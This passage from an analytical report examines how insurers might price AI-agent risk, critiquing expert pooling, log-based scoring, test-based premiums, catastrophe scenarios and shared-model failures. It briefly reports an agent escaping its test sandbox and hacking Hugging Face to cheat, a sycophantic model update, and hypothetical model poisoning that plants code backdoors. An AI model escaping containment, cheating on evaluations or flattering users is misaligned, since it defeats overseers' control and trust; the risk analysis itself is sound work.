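The choice matters just as much for the size of a loss. Suppose two experts agree that an agent's serious losses follow a Pareto tail above $10,000, but one thinks alpha is 1.5 and the other thinks it is 0.75. One in 1,000 of these losses would exceed $1 million by the first expert's estimate and $100 million by the second's.

| Pooling rule | Loss that 1 in 1,000 exceeds |
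|---|---|
| Average the two values of alpha | $4.6 million |
| Take the geometric mean of the two losses | $10 million |
| Average the two probability curves | $40 million |
| Take the ordinary mean of the two losses | $50.5 million |

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the natural choice is to average their probability curves, because this preserves the possibility of a heavy tail, which averaging alpha discards. Murray and colleagues in effect average the curves by picking an expert at random for each run. With nine experts, each supplies about 11% of the runs, so one pessimist can account for all of the worst 5%. The human panel's results were so skewed that their mean lay above the middle half of the distribution. Lorenz and Fritz instead use the median for skewed quantities, which gives steadier answers but can hide one panellist's well-founded warning.

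### Shared sources and errors along the chain

Pooling the experts' estimates, by any rule, does not remove an error they all share. The costs in the ransomware scenario come largely from surveys by the security company Sophos. These surveys asked victims about their most serious attack, so they may overstate the average cost. Every panellist, human or simulated, started from the same baseline, which probably also explains part of their agreement.

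IDEA's private first round stops experts from copying one another, but they can still rely on the same source. Murray and colleagues suggest having several experts each build a baseline before seeing anyone else's, which would be more expensive. Discussion can further reduce the experts' independence. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study that used Cooke's model, criticises Delphi for forcing agreement. IDEA doesn't require agreement, but people still move towards the group.

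In simulated panels, estimates vary less between personas than between models. Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points before mediation and 0.5 after it, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. A firm should therefore use several models and keep the first-round answers. It could also score the models on seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, and that they helped most when some panellists were unreliable.

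Small errors also compound along a chain of stages. If an expert overstates each of the nine probabilities by a tenth, the estimated chance of a successful attack is 2.4 times too high. If errors of that size were independent, some would cancel, and the typical error would be a factor of about 1.3. Asking experts for the chance that each stage succeeds, given that the previous one did, helps avoid inconsistent answers. Drawing every factor in a simulation run from the same expert also preserves the combined effect of that person's general optimism or pessimism.

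Within each expert's answers, the model treats the factors as independent, but gangs that find an attack profitable will probably launch more of them. Suppose each of the four main factors is equally likely to be half its average or one and a half times its average. If all four rise and fall together, the expected harm is 2.6 times what it would be if they varied independently. In a reply to a critic under the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the modellers say they could represent such links with copulas, but decided against it because experts would have to estimate even more parameters.

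### Benchmarks overtaken since the elicitation

The estimates for "2025 AI" are based on models that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks attempted and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The BountyBench figure was probably out of date even then, because it did not include newer models. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about fifteenfold in 14 months, so the models of December 2026 are probably much closer to the last column of the harm table than to the middle one.

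The estimates were linked to benchmark scores so that, as models improved, readers could look up the estimate for a higher score. This works until models solve the hardest task. Every later model then gets the same estimate, however much more it can do. The experts were also least certain at that end of the scale, where they had to imagine an AI that did not yet exist.

After that, someone has to choose harder tasks and question the experts again. This takes months with nine human experts, which is the best argument for simulated panels. Lorenz and Fritz reran the sea-level study on GPT-5.1 with observations published after the original study, and the model's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The new evidence did change the simulated panel's estimates, but its 2050 estimate was already about half the human one, and the update moved it further away.

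## Pricing an agent from logs of its actions

Expert estimates go out of date as models improve, but a firm that already runs an agent has newer evidence in its logs, which list the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the payments it sent. Xu and colleagues propose to use these logs to estimate a loss for each episode, rather than one for the whole AI product. An episode is one task that an agent carries out for one customer, together with its log.

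The customer matters because the same action can be harmless at one firm and ruinous at another. In the model, the assets exposed to the agent average $2,000 for a customer who only looks things up, $35,000 for a software company and $250,000 for a financial operations team.

### One log, step by step

In an example called DataSync, a coding agent must fix how a program reads dates and then run a migration (a script that rewrites existing records) on a live database. The log has ten actions: six reads, an edit to the program, a test run, the migration and a final check of the database.

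The first layer of the method sorts these actions into classes such as read, write, execute, message, database, financial and delete. It uses fixed rules that match known commands and terms, so anyone can check why an action ended up in its class. The rules make mistakes, such as classing a coding job as financial because of the words in it.

The second layer scores each action on five properties. The table gives the scores for the migration.

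| Property | What it measures | Score | Weight in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility (I) | How hard the action is to undo | 0.90 | multiplies the rest |
| Reach (B) | How many files, records or services it affects | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty (U) | How much the agent's choice might vary between runs | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Timing (T) | When in the task it happens | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Attribution (A) | How clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent | 0.90 | 0.25 |

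The action's score is

r = I × (w_B × s(B) + w_U × U + w_T × T + w_A × A)

where each w is a weight and s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The migration scores 0.621. The edit scores 0.081 because the agent can easily undo it, and the other eight actions have an irreversibility of zero, so they score zero. By default, a sent email has an irreversibility of 0.80, a completed payment 0.90 and a permanent deletion 1.00. A firm with good backups should lower the figure for deletions.

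The score for the whole log, R, is 0.6 times the average action score plus 0.4 times the average of the worst 20% of actions. The ten actions in DataSync have an average score of 0.070. Xu and colleagues use the score of the worst action, 0.621, as the average of the worst 20%, and get an R of 0.290. But 20% of ten actions is two actions, and the worst two average 0.351, so R should be 0.183.

The third layer converts R into a chance of failure, p = s(6R − 3), and then into dollars. An R of 0.290 gives a p of 22.1%, while an R of 0.183 gives 13.0%. The difference matters because the example's alarm stops an irreversible action when p exceeds 15%. Under the method's own 20% rule, the alarm would not trigger and the migration would go ahead.

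The 20% rule also lets harmless actions dilute a dangerous one. If the agent read another 90 files and the other scores stayed the same, p would fall to 5.3%, even though the migration would be just as risky. A customer could therefore lower its premium by having its agent read more files.

### From a score to a premium

The expected claim from one episode is

L = p × v × (1 − rho) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

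S is the cost of a failure, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit, so the last part of the formula is the average amount the policy covers. Rho is the share of this amount the customer retains, and v is the log's average attribution score, which reduces the claim when it would be hard to prove that the agent caused the loss.

DataSync skips the contract terms and multiplies p by an assumed cost of $29,200, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. The premium is then

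P = (1 + theta) × E[L] + lambda × CVaR_95(L) + administrative cost

Here theta is a 5% margin, lambda is 0.3, CVaR_95 is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and the administrative cost is $50. Xu and colleagues put CVaR_95 at about $18,327 and get a premium of $12,324.

That CVaR is too low. If 22.1% of cases are failures and failures cost $29,200 on average, the worst 5% of cases are all failures and must average at least $29,200, so the premium should be at least $15,586. Either premium is a lot to pay for one coding job, and having an engineer review the work would be cheaper. A review costs $80 in the study's defaults, so one done before the migration would pay for itself if it cut the expected loss by just over 1%.

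An insurer can't price a task from its log, because the log doesn't exist until the task runs. Xu and colleagues would use logs of completed tasks to set rates, and only the log so far of a running task to trigger a review. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) goes further and prices each action before it runs. The agent may proceed only if a cautious estimate of the action's cost is within a reserve that shrinks as the agent uses it. Otherwise the system substitutes a safer action or escalates the decision.

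For a payment agent, both approaches depend on telling good payments from bad ones, but a payment to a supplier and one to a fraudster belong to the same class and are equally irreversible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may choose the same type of action on repeated runs but a different recipient, and that their uncertainty score barely captures this.

### A simulation that marks its own work

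In 25,000 simulated episodes, a uniform price for all customers differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode. Pricing from the logs reduced the error to $569.

A single price for all customers is an easy baseline to beat. The study assumes an average loss per episode of $75,200 for financial tasks, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for documents. A single price set at the average of the four, $19,900, overcharges the three groups with lower losses by $17,000 to $19,600 and undercharges financial customers by $55,300. An insurer could correct for these differences by asking what the agent is for, without reading any logs. Xu and colleagues found that pricing by customer and task helped, but less than using the logs.

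The bigger problem is that the log already contained a slightly noisy version of the right answers. For each episode, the simulator drew a true probability of failure and multiplied it by an assumed average cost for that type of task to get the "true" expected loss. It then generated the actions' scores from the same probability, with a little noise added, so the pricing rule only had to recover that probability from the scores. The estimated and true probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 would mean that they put the episodes in exactly the same order.

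The $569 error measures how far the pricing rule departs from the researchers' own loss model. It would still be $569 if real failures cost ten times as much as the researchers assumed.

The test also can't show whether the assumed tail has the right shape. The study assumes that the cost of a financial failure follows a lognormal distribution with a median of about $163,000 and a sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 1.5. At that sigma, 1 failure in 1,000 costs more than $16.8 million. With a sigma of 2 and the same median, 1 in 1,000 would cost more than $78.6 million. Rerunning the simulation with the higher sigma would generate new "true" losses from that distribution, and the pricing rule could again look accurate.

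A simulation can still expose a bad pricing formula, because a premium that fails under assumptions chosen to suit it is unlikely to do better in practice. Xu and colleagues tested whether premiums would cover a simulated insurer's claims and administrative costs. With lambda at 0.3, as in DataSync, premiums covered both in only 23.8% of runs. Raising lambda to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers would buy at that price. Without the CVaR charge, premiums rarely covered both, even when the insurer used the logs to estimate the chance of failure. Real insurers also have capital and reinsurance, which the simulation left out.

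### Real logs with invented customers

The real logs come from *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large collection of programming tasks made by planting bugs in 128 open-source Python projects. Agents, mostly running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried to fix the bugs in isolated test environments and succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts. The failures caused no losses beyond the cost of computing.

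Xu and colleagues took 1,000 of these logs and attached customers, assets and losses to them. They then compared ways of choosing which episodes a person should check.

| Rule for intervening | Share of episodes checked | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Whenever a dangerous type of tool appears | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| When a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
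| When the expected saving exceeds the cost of the check | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last rule produced the reported 72% cut. It gave about the same protection as the AI panel with little more than a third of the checks, which is useful if the assumed savings are roughly right. The study assumed that a check removes a set share of the expected claim, and did not rerun the agents with a reviewer watching. If reviewers in practice prevented 40% of the losses they were shown, no rule for choosing episodes could cut the average loss by more than 40%.

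The study's "worst 5%" figure is the average for the 50 logs with the highest expected claims, so it also isn't the expected shortfall that an insurer needs. The study uses random individual losses only in its solvency simulations. Expected claims can't distinguish frequent small losses from rare ruinous ones, as in the earlier example of the email and database agents, which had the same average yearly loss.

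One test used real rather than invented outcomes. On 5,000 logs, the researchers checked whether higher risk scores went with failed bug fixes. Their model had an AUC of 0.637, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run had a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 63.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools did slightly better, at 0.676, but its scores would be hard to explain to a customer disputing a claim.

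On its own, R, the number that drives the loss formula, had an AUC of 0.548, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Converting R to a probability can't improve the AUC, because the conversion keeps the logs in the same order. The rest of the model's accuracy must come from other information in the log. The uncertainty score was missing because each log recorded only one run. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, the relationship between R and failure could even reverse, because some agents failed by doing too little after a policy blocked them from acting.

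A failed bug fix is also a poor proxy for a costly accident, because an agent can fail to fix a bug without causing harm, or fix it and delete the customer's data in the process.

The expert audit was weaker than it looks. A second expert reviewed 300 of the logs with suggested labels already filled in and left 295 unchanged. The suggestions may well have anchored the expert's answers. When asked whether the reasoning behind the loss made sense, the auditors gave a full "yes" for only 53.7% of the logs and a partial "yes" for the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses.

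### Checking invented losses against public ones

To tie the dollar figures to real events, Xu and colleagues used two outside sources. The first was the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents. They matched 10,036 of its 10,037 incidents to at least one of their types of loss, such as exposed data or disrupted operations, so the list of types has few gaps for ordinary security incidents. But types this broad would be expected to cover most incidents, and the match rate doesn't measure how often agents cause them.

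The second source was a set of 31 public events, most with a dollar figure. The losses range from $812 for Air Canada's chatbot error to $2.3 billion for the attack on Change Healthcare. They can be used to catch an absurd assumption, such as a maximum of $10,000 for any financial failure. But almost any curve would fit somewhere in a range that wide, and famous losses are not a random sample. The set also has only two cases for finance and one for documents.

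One of the finance cases allows a rough test of the tail. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out erroneous orders that cost it about $460 million. Xu and colleagues cite the case as evidence for a heavy tail, yet under their curve for financial tasks, each failure has only about a 1 in 17 million chance of causing a loss that large. The curve might still suit a small company's accounts department, which couldn't lose that much, but it would dangerously underestimate the chance of such large losses at a trading firm.

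### Why the theorem needs a bounded role

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent from its logs only if it has a defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and comparable past logs. They support this with a theorem about how many episodes an insurer needs before prices based on logs reliably beat a single price. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and scaling the log's features so that their combined length is at most 1, the number is

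n ≈ B^4 × d / Delta^2

B is the largest possible claim, d is the number of features that describe a log, and Delta is how much perfect use of the logs would reduce the average squared pricing error. The theorem guarantees nothing unless B and d are both finite. A policy limit keeps B finite, and a defined role keeps d finite by limiting the kinds of action and the length of the log.

Even with bounds, the guarantee can require a very large number of episodes. Suppose a log has up to 75 steps with five scores each, so d is 375. Suppose also that the limit is $200,000 and that the differences in expected claims that can be inferred from the logs are typically $10,000, so Delta is $10,000 squared. The formula then gives about 60 million episodes. Raising the limit to $2 million without making the logs more informative would multiply that number by 10,000. These are worst-case numbers, and an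 insurer might well need far fewer episodes.

The theorem gives conditions under which pricing from logs works. An agent that doesn't meet them might still be predictable, so the theorem doesn't prove that pricing a general-purpose agent is impossible. It also assumes that episodes are independent, which is false when one model update changes thousands of them, and it concerns average claims rather than rare, very large ones. The better argument for giving an agent a defined role is that without one, neither the customer nor the claims adjuster can tell which activities the premium covers.

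### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues would start from tests of the agent instead of logs of its work. They call the results "quasi-actuarial data" and put them into a premium formula:

premium = severity × probability × usage × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many policies failing together. The probability of failure comes from performance evaluations, which count how often the agent fails on tasks like those it will face. Usage could be the number of tasks or the volume of text processed, which the model provider could report much as a device in a lorry reports mileage. Suppose an agent fails 2 in 10,000 test tasks, a failure costs $500 on average and the customer runs 100,000 tasks a year. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. Adjustments of 1.2 raise this to $12,000, and a profit margin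 of 20% of the premium brings the premium to $15,000.

Unlike claims, tests describe the current version of this particular agent. An industry average would hide the difference between a well-guarded system and a poorly guarded one built on the same model. Tests also avoid the circularity of the simulation, because the agent either completes the task or doesn't. But they don't provide the $500 figure. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating it from past incidents and the cost of similar human mistakes, which should work reasonably well for a wrong refund and much less well for a failure with no human equivalent.

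For the largest losses they rely on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent do harm. They argue that an agent that never makes an unauthorised payment under sustained attack has a "meaningfully truncated" tail. That is too generous, because a failed attack shows only that these testers didn't succeed with the methods they tried, and a thief may have better ones. A successful attack is more informative, since it reveals a loss the firm should plan for. A hard limit on what the agent can pay, enforced outside the model, would be far more convincing evidence of a truncated tail.

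Some insurers already rely on such tests. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained cover through a certification from the company where Trout works, after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Even if the agent had passed every test and the tests had resembled ordinary use, the upper bound from the rule of three would be about 51 failures in 100,000 tasks. Forecasts of rare model behaviour could extend the estimate further, but using them would mean trusting an extrapolation.

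Experience with older AI insurance is encouraging for common failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and says this cover suits "high frequency, low severity events". According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company uses a model's past results to estimate the chance that it will underperform in the future. This works when a model makes errors often enough for the insurer to estimate their rate. Zhu is more cautious about agents and writes that developers' evaluations "do not constitute actuarial loss experience", though they can reveal how losses might arise.

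### No published comparison with claims

Insurers could test whether scores predict claims by scoring many insured agents and tracking whether those with worse scores produce more claims. No insurer appears to have published such a comparison, whether the scores come from logs or from tests. Trout and colleagues say that insurers have yet to learn which evaluation methods best predict claims, and they warn that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices.

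Insurance policies that would supply the claims data are only now being introduced. From 1 January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will offer cover to businesses that deploy agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy may cover money lost through an agent's unapproved actions and usage charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop. Because cover is triggered by a defined "AI Incident", claims involving AI should be easier to identify than those made under older cyber policies.

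Insurers could use small claims to test the scores fairly soon. Suppose agents with bad scores have a 2% chance of a small claim each year, and agents with good scores have a 1% chance. An insurer would need about 2,300 policies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, at the usual 5% significance level. If claims above $1 million were a hundred times rarer than small claims in both groups, the insurer would need about 235,000 policies in each to run the same test on them.

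## Scenarios for catastrophes that have not happened

Insurers have no claims for some catastrophes. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the US government shares the largest losses. To find out what a new kind of attack could cost, the Treasury sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and asks how much they would lose.

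Carpenter and colleagues reproduce one of these requests, in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury specifies the street corner, the quantities of explosive and caesium, and the wind, which carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Each insurer must estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims in the affected area.

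This detail lets an insurer calculate its loss by looking up which of its policies cover addresses in the contaminated zone. If it finds 300 buildings and expects $2 million of damage to each, it reports $600 million and can check whether it would survive paying that much. An insurer with no policies in that part of Atlanta reports zero, even if it insures many buildings in Chicago. A scenario therefore gives each insurer a single possible loss rather than a distribution.

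The Treasury's request also leaves out how likely the attack is. The $600 million loss adds $600,000 to the insurer's average yearly loss if the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, but only $6,000 if the chance is 1 in 100,000. Without a probability, the insurer can test its finances against the loss but can't set a premium.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this exercise to AI and add the probability estimates it lacks. They call the process dark speculation. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed catastrophe scenario. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is and what it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result and writes the next scenario. Unlike managers in a bank's scenario workshop, the underwriters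 would not be estimating the risk of their own department.

The writers of a scenario have to set out, in order, what each person and AI system does. Ideally they include a step at which somebody could have prevented the loss. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to help design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway to it. The AI provider could have noticed the terrorist's request and alerted the authorities. Finding such a step gives the writers something to fix, even if the underwriters' estimate of the scenario's probability turns out to be useless.

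Each new scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and an imagined event moves to the observed group when it happens. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, describes a recent case. During a test of a new OpenAI model in July 2026, an agent escaped its isolated environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to steal information that would help it cheat. Researchers had worried about such escapes for years and now have a case to study.

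The estimate adds the observed and imagined groups:

estimated yearly loss = lambda_O × m_O + lambda_I × m_I

Here lambda is the number of events per year, m is their average cost, and O and I stand for observed and imagined. Suppose a firm has had two losses in four years, averaging $5 million each, or $2.5 million a year. The underwriters estimate that an imagined catastrophe has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $400 million. That adds $2 million a year, for a total of $4.5 million. Events that nobody has imagined add nothing to this total, so even a perfect estimate of the other two groups would leave out part of the risk.

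### The comparison with history alone

An analyst who relied only on history would estimate $2.5 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow that this analyst might think of the catastrophe anyway, with probability d, and calculate the analyst's average error as

(d − 1) × lambda_I × m_I

If d is 25%, the analyst is $1.5 million too low on average.

However, they measure this error against the dark-speculation estimate, not true losses. By that measure, history alone always falls short, because the dark-speculation estimate adds a positive term. Suppose the true chance of the imagined catastrophe is 1 in 2,000. The true average loss is then $2.7 million, so the dark-speculation estimate is $1.8 million too high and history alone is only $0.2 million too low. If the observed part is right, adding a scenario brings the total closer to the truth only when the underwriters' figure for it is less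 than twice the correct one.

Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' cost estimates, but they assume these errors average to zero. That is optimistic for rare events, where people's estimates tend to be several times too high or too low. If underwriters are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, their estimates average about five times the true value.

The model also assumes that the average loss is finite. If losses had a tail as heavy as the one Henderson and colleagues fitted to cyber catastrophes, m_I would not exist unless something capped the losses.

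The formulas differ in how they combine several scenarios of the same kind. One adds up the expected losses from every round of scenario writing, while another divides that sum by the number of rounds. Ten scenarios about payment agents, each with an expected loss of $1 million a year, could add either $10 million or $1 million to the annual estimate. Adding counts some losses more than once if the scenarios overlap. Averaging means that a new, mild scenario can lower the estimate, even though the firm has discovered another way to lose money.

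Researchers have argued that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it keeps producing new scenarios. Speculation makes estimates more accurate only if its bias is limited, but its value for decisions is easier to defend. A firm that overestimates the risk of a catastrophe wastes some money on safeguards, while one that never considers it may go bankrupt.

### Does a vivid story seem more likely?

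Every detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, because more has to happen. If a catastrophe takes five steps, and each has a 30% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the whole sequence has a 0.24% chance.

People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion was only one of many possible reasons for a suspension.

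Separating the writers from the underwriters doesn't remove this effect, since the underwriters read the same story. In the dark-speculation model, the separation corrects an exaggerated story if underwriters get more sceptical as the catastrophe gets larger, but Carpenter and colleagues have no data to support that assumption. They also consider the case where underwriters are as alarmed as the writers. In that case, an analyst who never saw the story might make a better decision, because the alarming estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason.

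An agency could run a simple test of whether a scenario's detail inflates underwriters' probability estimates. It could give half the underwriters a single line, such as "a hijacked agent empties a customer's account", and the other half the full story. If the full story gets the higher probability, the detail has inflated the estimate.

Detail still helps in estimating costs, as the Atlanta example shows, and in the model its only statistical benefit is less noisy loss estimates. The agency could reasonably ask for the probability of a broad type of event, such as any radioactive bomb in a large US city, and use the detailed stories only to estimate what such an event would cost. It would need several stories of each type, because a story about one bomb in one set of wind conditions can't cover the range of possible costs.

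### Knowing when the list is complete

In the model, the agency keeps writing stories as long as the next one is worth more than it costs. But the agency has to guess the next story's value, because that value depends on what nobody has imagined yet.

The agency could instead watch for when the team stops coming up with new stories. If the last 20 stories were all variations on earlier ones, then by the rule of three, no more than about 15% of the team's next stories are likely to be new. This limit reflects what the team can still imagine, which may have little to do with how many catastrophes are possible.

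Two teams working separately could do somewhat better by comparing their lists to estimate how many types of catastrophe both have missed. Suppose each team lists 40 types and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has then found half of the first team's types. If it has also found half of all types, there are 80, and the two teams have listed 60 of them. But teams that read the same research and news will miss the same things, so the overlap makes their combined list look more complete than it is. Rasmussen's reactor team did not single out fire in the three years it spent on its list.

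A list of scenarios can also give too much attention to some threats and too little to others. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, then matched the threats to 3,054 public incidents. Seven products publicly offered cover for model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three offered it for deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type of incident. Drift may go unreported because it is gradual. Still, the products seem to reflect what insurers found easy to imagine and describe more than the incidents that had been occurring.

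AI could make the gaps in a list of scenarios worse. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a misaligned system might prefer harms that its overseers haven't thought of, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which would also keep them from malicious people. But fewer underwriters could then question the probabilities, and fewer outsiders could notice what is missing. Nobody can show that such a list is complete, and a long one may make its owners overconfident about what is not on it.

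### One model behind thousands of firms

Insurers can easily imagine a fault in a model that thousands of their customers share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments, according to a figure Trout and colleagues cite from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The largest of the three must therefore have more than 26% of the market. If an insurer's 10,000 customers each used one provider, in the same proportions as the market, a fault at the largest provider could affect more than 2,600 of them.

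The real number could be much smaller. Providers run several families of models at once, and a fault in one does not necessarily affect the others. Most application developers also keep a backup model from another provider. A backup works well in an outage, when everyone can see that the model has stopped, but it is little help if the model keeps running and makes bad decisions, because nobody knows to switch.

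Mild versions of both problems have already occurred. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release. Laux and colleagues describe this as the first shutdown of a consumer AI model forced by the US government. The model returned on 1 July. Few firms had probably come to depend on it in three days, but a shutdown after a year of use could have stopped work at thousands of firms.

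Firms that use different AI models can still share a weakness. Trout and colleagues mention a vulnerability that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud services that agents run on. A court ruling that made companies liable for more of their agents' mistakes would also raise losses on many policies at once, without any technical fault.

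The closest large precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to the company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Henderson and colleagues used a cost of $1.7 billion in their cyber study, while Trout and colleagues cite an estimate more than three times as high, $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies alone. Since estimates differ this much for a past outage, a forecast for one that hasn't happened needs a very wide range.

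A faulty model could also do damage more slowly than CrowdStrike's update did. Suppose an update makes the payment agents at 3,000 firms send 1% of their payments to the wrong account, and each firm makes 200 payments a day averaging $2,000. They would misdirect $12 million a day. Before any recoveries, the total would be $36 million if somebody notices after three days and $720 million if nobody notices for 60 days. The estimate depends heavily on how long the fault goes unnoticed, and the CrowdStrike outage provides no evidence about that because everybody noticed it immediately.

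Nobody seems to have published an AI catastrophe model with event probabilities. Laux and colleagues sort AI events into six families, ranging from copyright disputes to failures in the AI supply chain, and provide a grid on which insurers can mark what their policies cover. The result is a well-organised list of scenarios without probabilities or catastrophe losses. Trout and colleagues call for scenarios that also include the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years and the capital an insurer would need. Those estimates would require event probabilities.

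### Why a larger portfolio doesn't help

In August 2026, Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), published a hypothetical example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $15,000 premium and a $2 million limit. In an ordinary year, about 2% of customers make a claim, and the average claim is $250,000. The insurer collects $150 million in premiums and pays out $50 million in claims, before its expenses.

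In the example, 4,000 of these customers also use the same AI coding assistant, which is exposed to a common failure of the kind that Xu and colleagues model. In one year out of 100, a fault in the assistant costs each of the 4,000 customers $100,000, and in the other 99 years the assistant works properly. The table shows the standard deviation of the average claim per policy, assuming that every ordinary claim is exactly $250,000 and that the share of customers who use the assistant stays at 40%.

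| Number of policies | Ordinary claims only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,500 | $5,300 |
| 10,000 | $350 | $3,995 |
| 1,000,000 | $35 | $3,980 |

In the bad year the shared fault costs an average of $40,000 per policy, however many policies there are. The formula from Xu and colleagues gives a floor of $3,980, which is $40,000 times the square root of 0.01 × 0.99.

Spreading customers across models helps. If 10% of customers used each of four assistants, and each assistant had an independent 1% chance of a fault, the floor would fall by half, to $1,990. A bad year would be about four times as likely, but it would usually cost only a quarter as much. But an insurer has limited room to spread this risk because three providers are behind most deployments, and four assistants built on the same model would count as one assistant.

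### A ceiling in place of a probability

Gen Re would object to the 1% in that calculation. In its version, somebody poisons the assistant's model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event. Gen Re treats this as Knightian uncertainty, where the probability is "not estimable", like betting on the colour of a marble drawn from a frosted glass jar. A computer model will still produce a price, but only from an assumed probability.

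An insurer can still calculate the most it could pay, using only the number of customers and the limit on each policy. If attackers used the backdoor against all 4,000 customers, each with a $2 million limit, the insurer would owe at most $8 billion, or 53 times its yearly premium income. A clause that limits payment for shared software failures to $100,000 per policy cuts this to $400 million.

The smaller figure was chosen with reinsurance in mind. Reinsurers often take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and losses, and cap their losses at around 300% of the premium they receive. The $400 million loss and the $50 million of ordinary claims add up to 300% of the $150 million premium. Without the clause, even an insurer that had reinsured its entire portfolio under such a cap would have to pay $7.6 billion itself.

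Some insurance contracts already exclude extreme losses. Lloyd's of London, for example, requires standalone cyber policies written in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks.

The ceiling depends on knowing which customers use which sources. Gen Re acknowledges that a shared source missing from the insurer's map could affect more than 4,000 customers. Even then, the limit would cap the loss at $1 billion, the total if all 10,000 customers claimed. The map is difficult to draw. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what the company uses it for.

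The insurer must also recognise the shared cause. If thieves exploited the backdoor at different firms over many months, some claims might look like unrelated break-ins, and the ordinary $2 million limit would apply to each. If the insurer failed to connect even 500 of the 4,000 claims, those 500 could cost $1 billion. The same customers may also hold professional liability or other policies with the insurer, and a limit in the cyber policy would not cap losses under those policies.

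A ceiling can also be far above any likely loss. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) makes this point about subscription software, where the sum of customers' usage caps is a "loose" upper bound on the provider's costs. If the backdoor led 10% of the 4,000 customers to make claims averaging $50,000, the insurer would pay $20 million, a twentieth of its ceiling.

The clause shifts up to $7.6 billion of possible losses back to the customers, or $1.9 million each, and does not cap what they can lose. A firm that wants to cap its own losses has to limit what the agent can access or spend.

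### What a rough probability adds

Leung and colleagues, however, consider the probability "partially assessable" because model providers publish records of their past incidents, although these are sparse. They argue that the main obstacles to insuring a shared model failure are that the losses occur together and that customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. They found no public product that covers such losses across many insurers.

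The providers' records are better evidence about short outages than about a poisoned model. Using the outages to estimate the risk of a poisoned model would mean extrapolating far beyond the data, and possibly to a different kind of event. Gen Re makes a similar objection. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful because, they say, nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite having very little data. But those insurers' early results were weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown.

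Gen Re is right that no data can currently distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of its backdoor from a 1 in 100 chance. But the price an insurer sets for the cover still implies an assumption about that probability. If the insurer charges each of the 4,000 customers an extra $1,000 a year and every claim would reach the $100,000 limit, it breaks even on this risk at a probability of 1%. If it charges nothing extra, it either treats the probability as negligible or pays for the risk out of its other profits.

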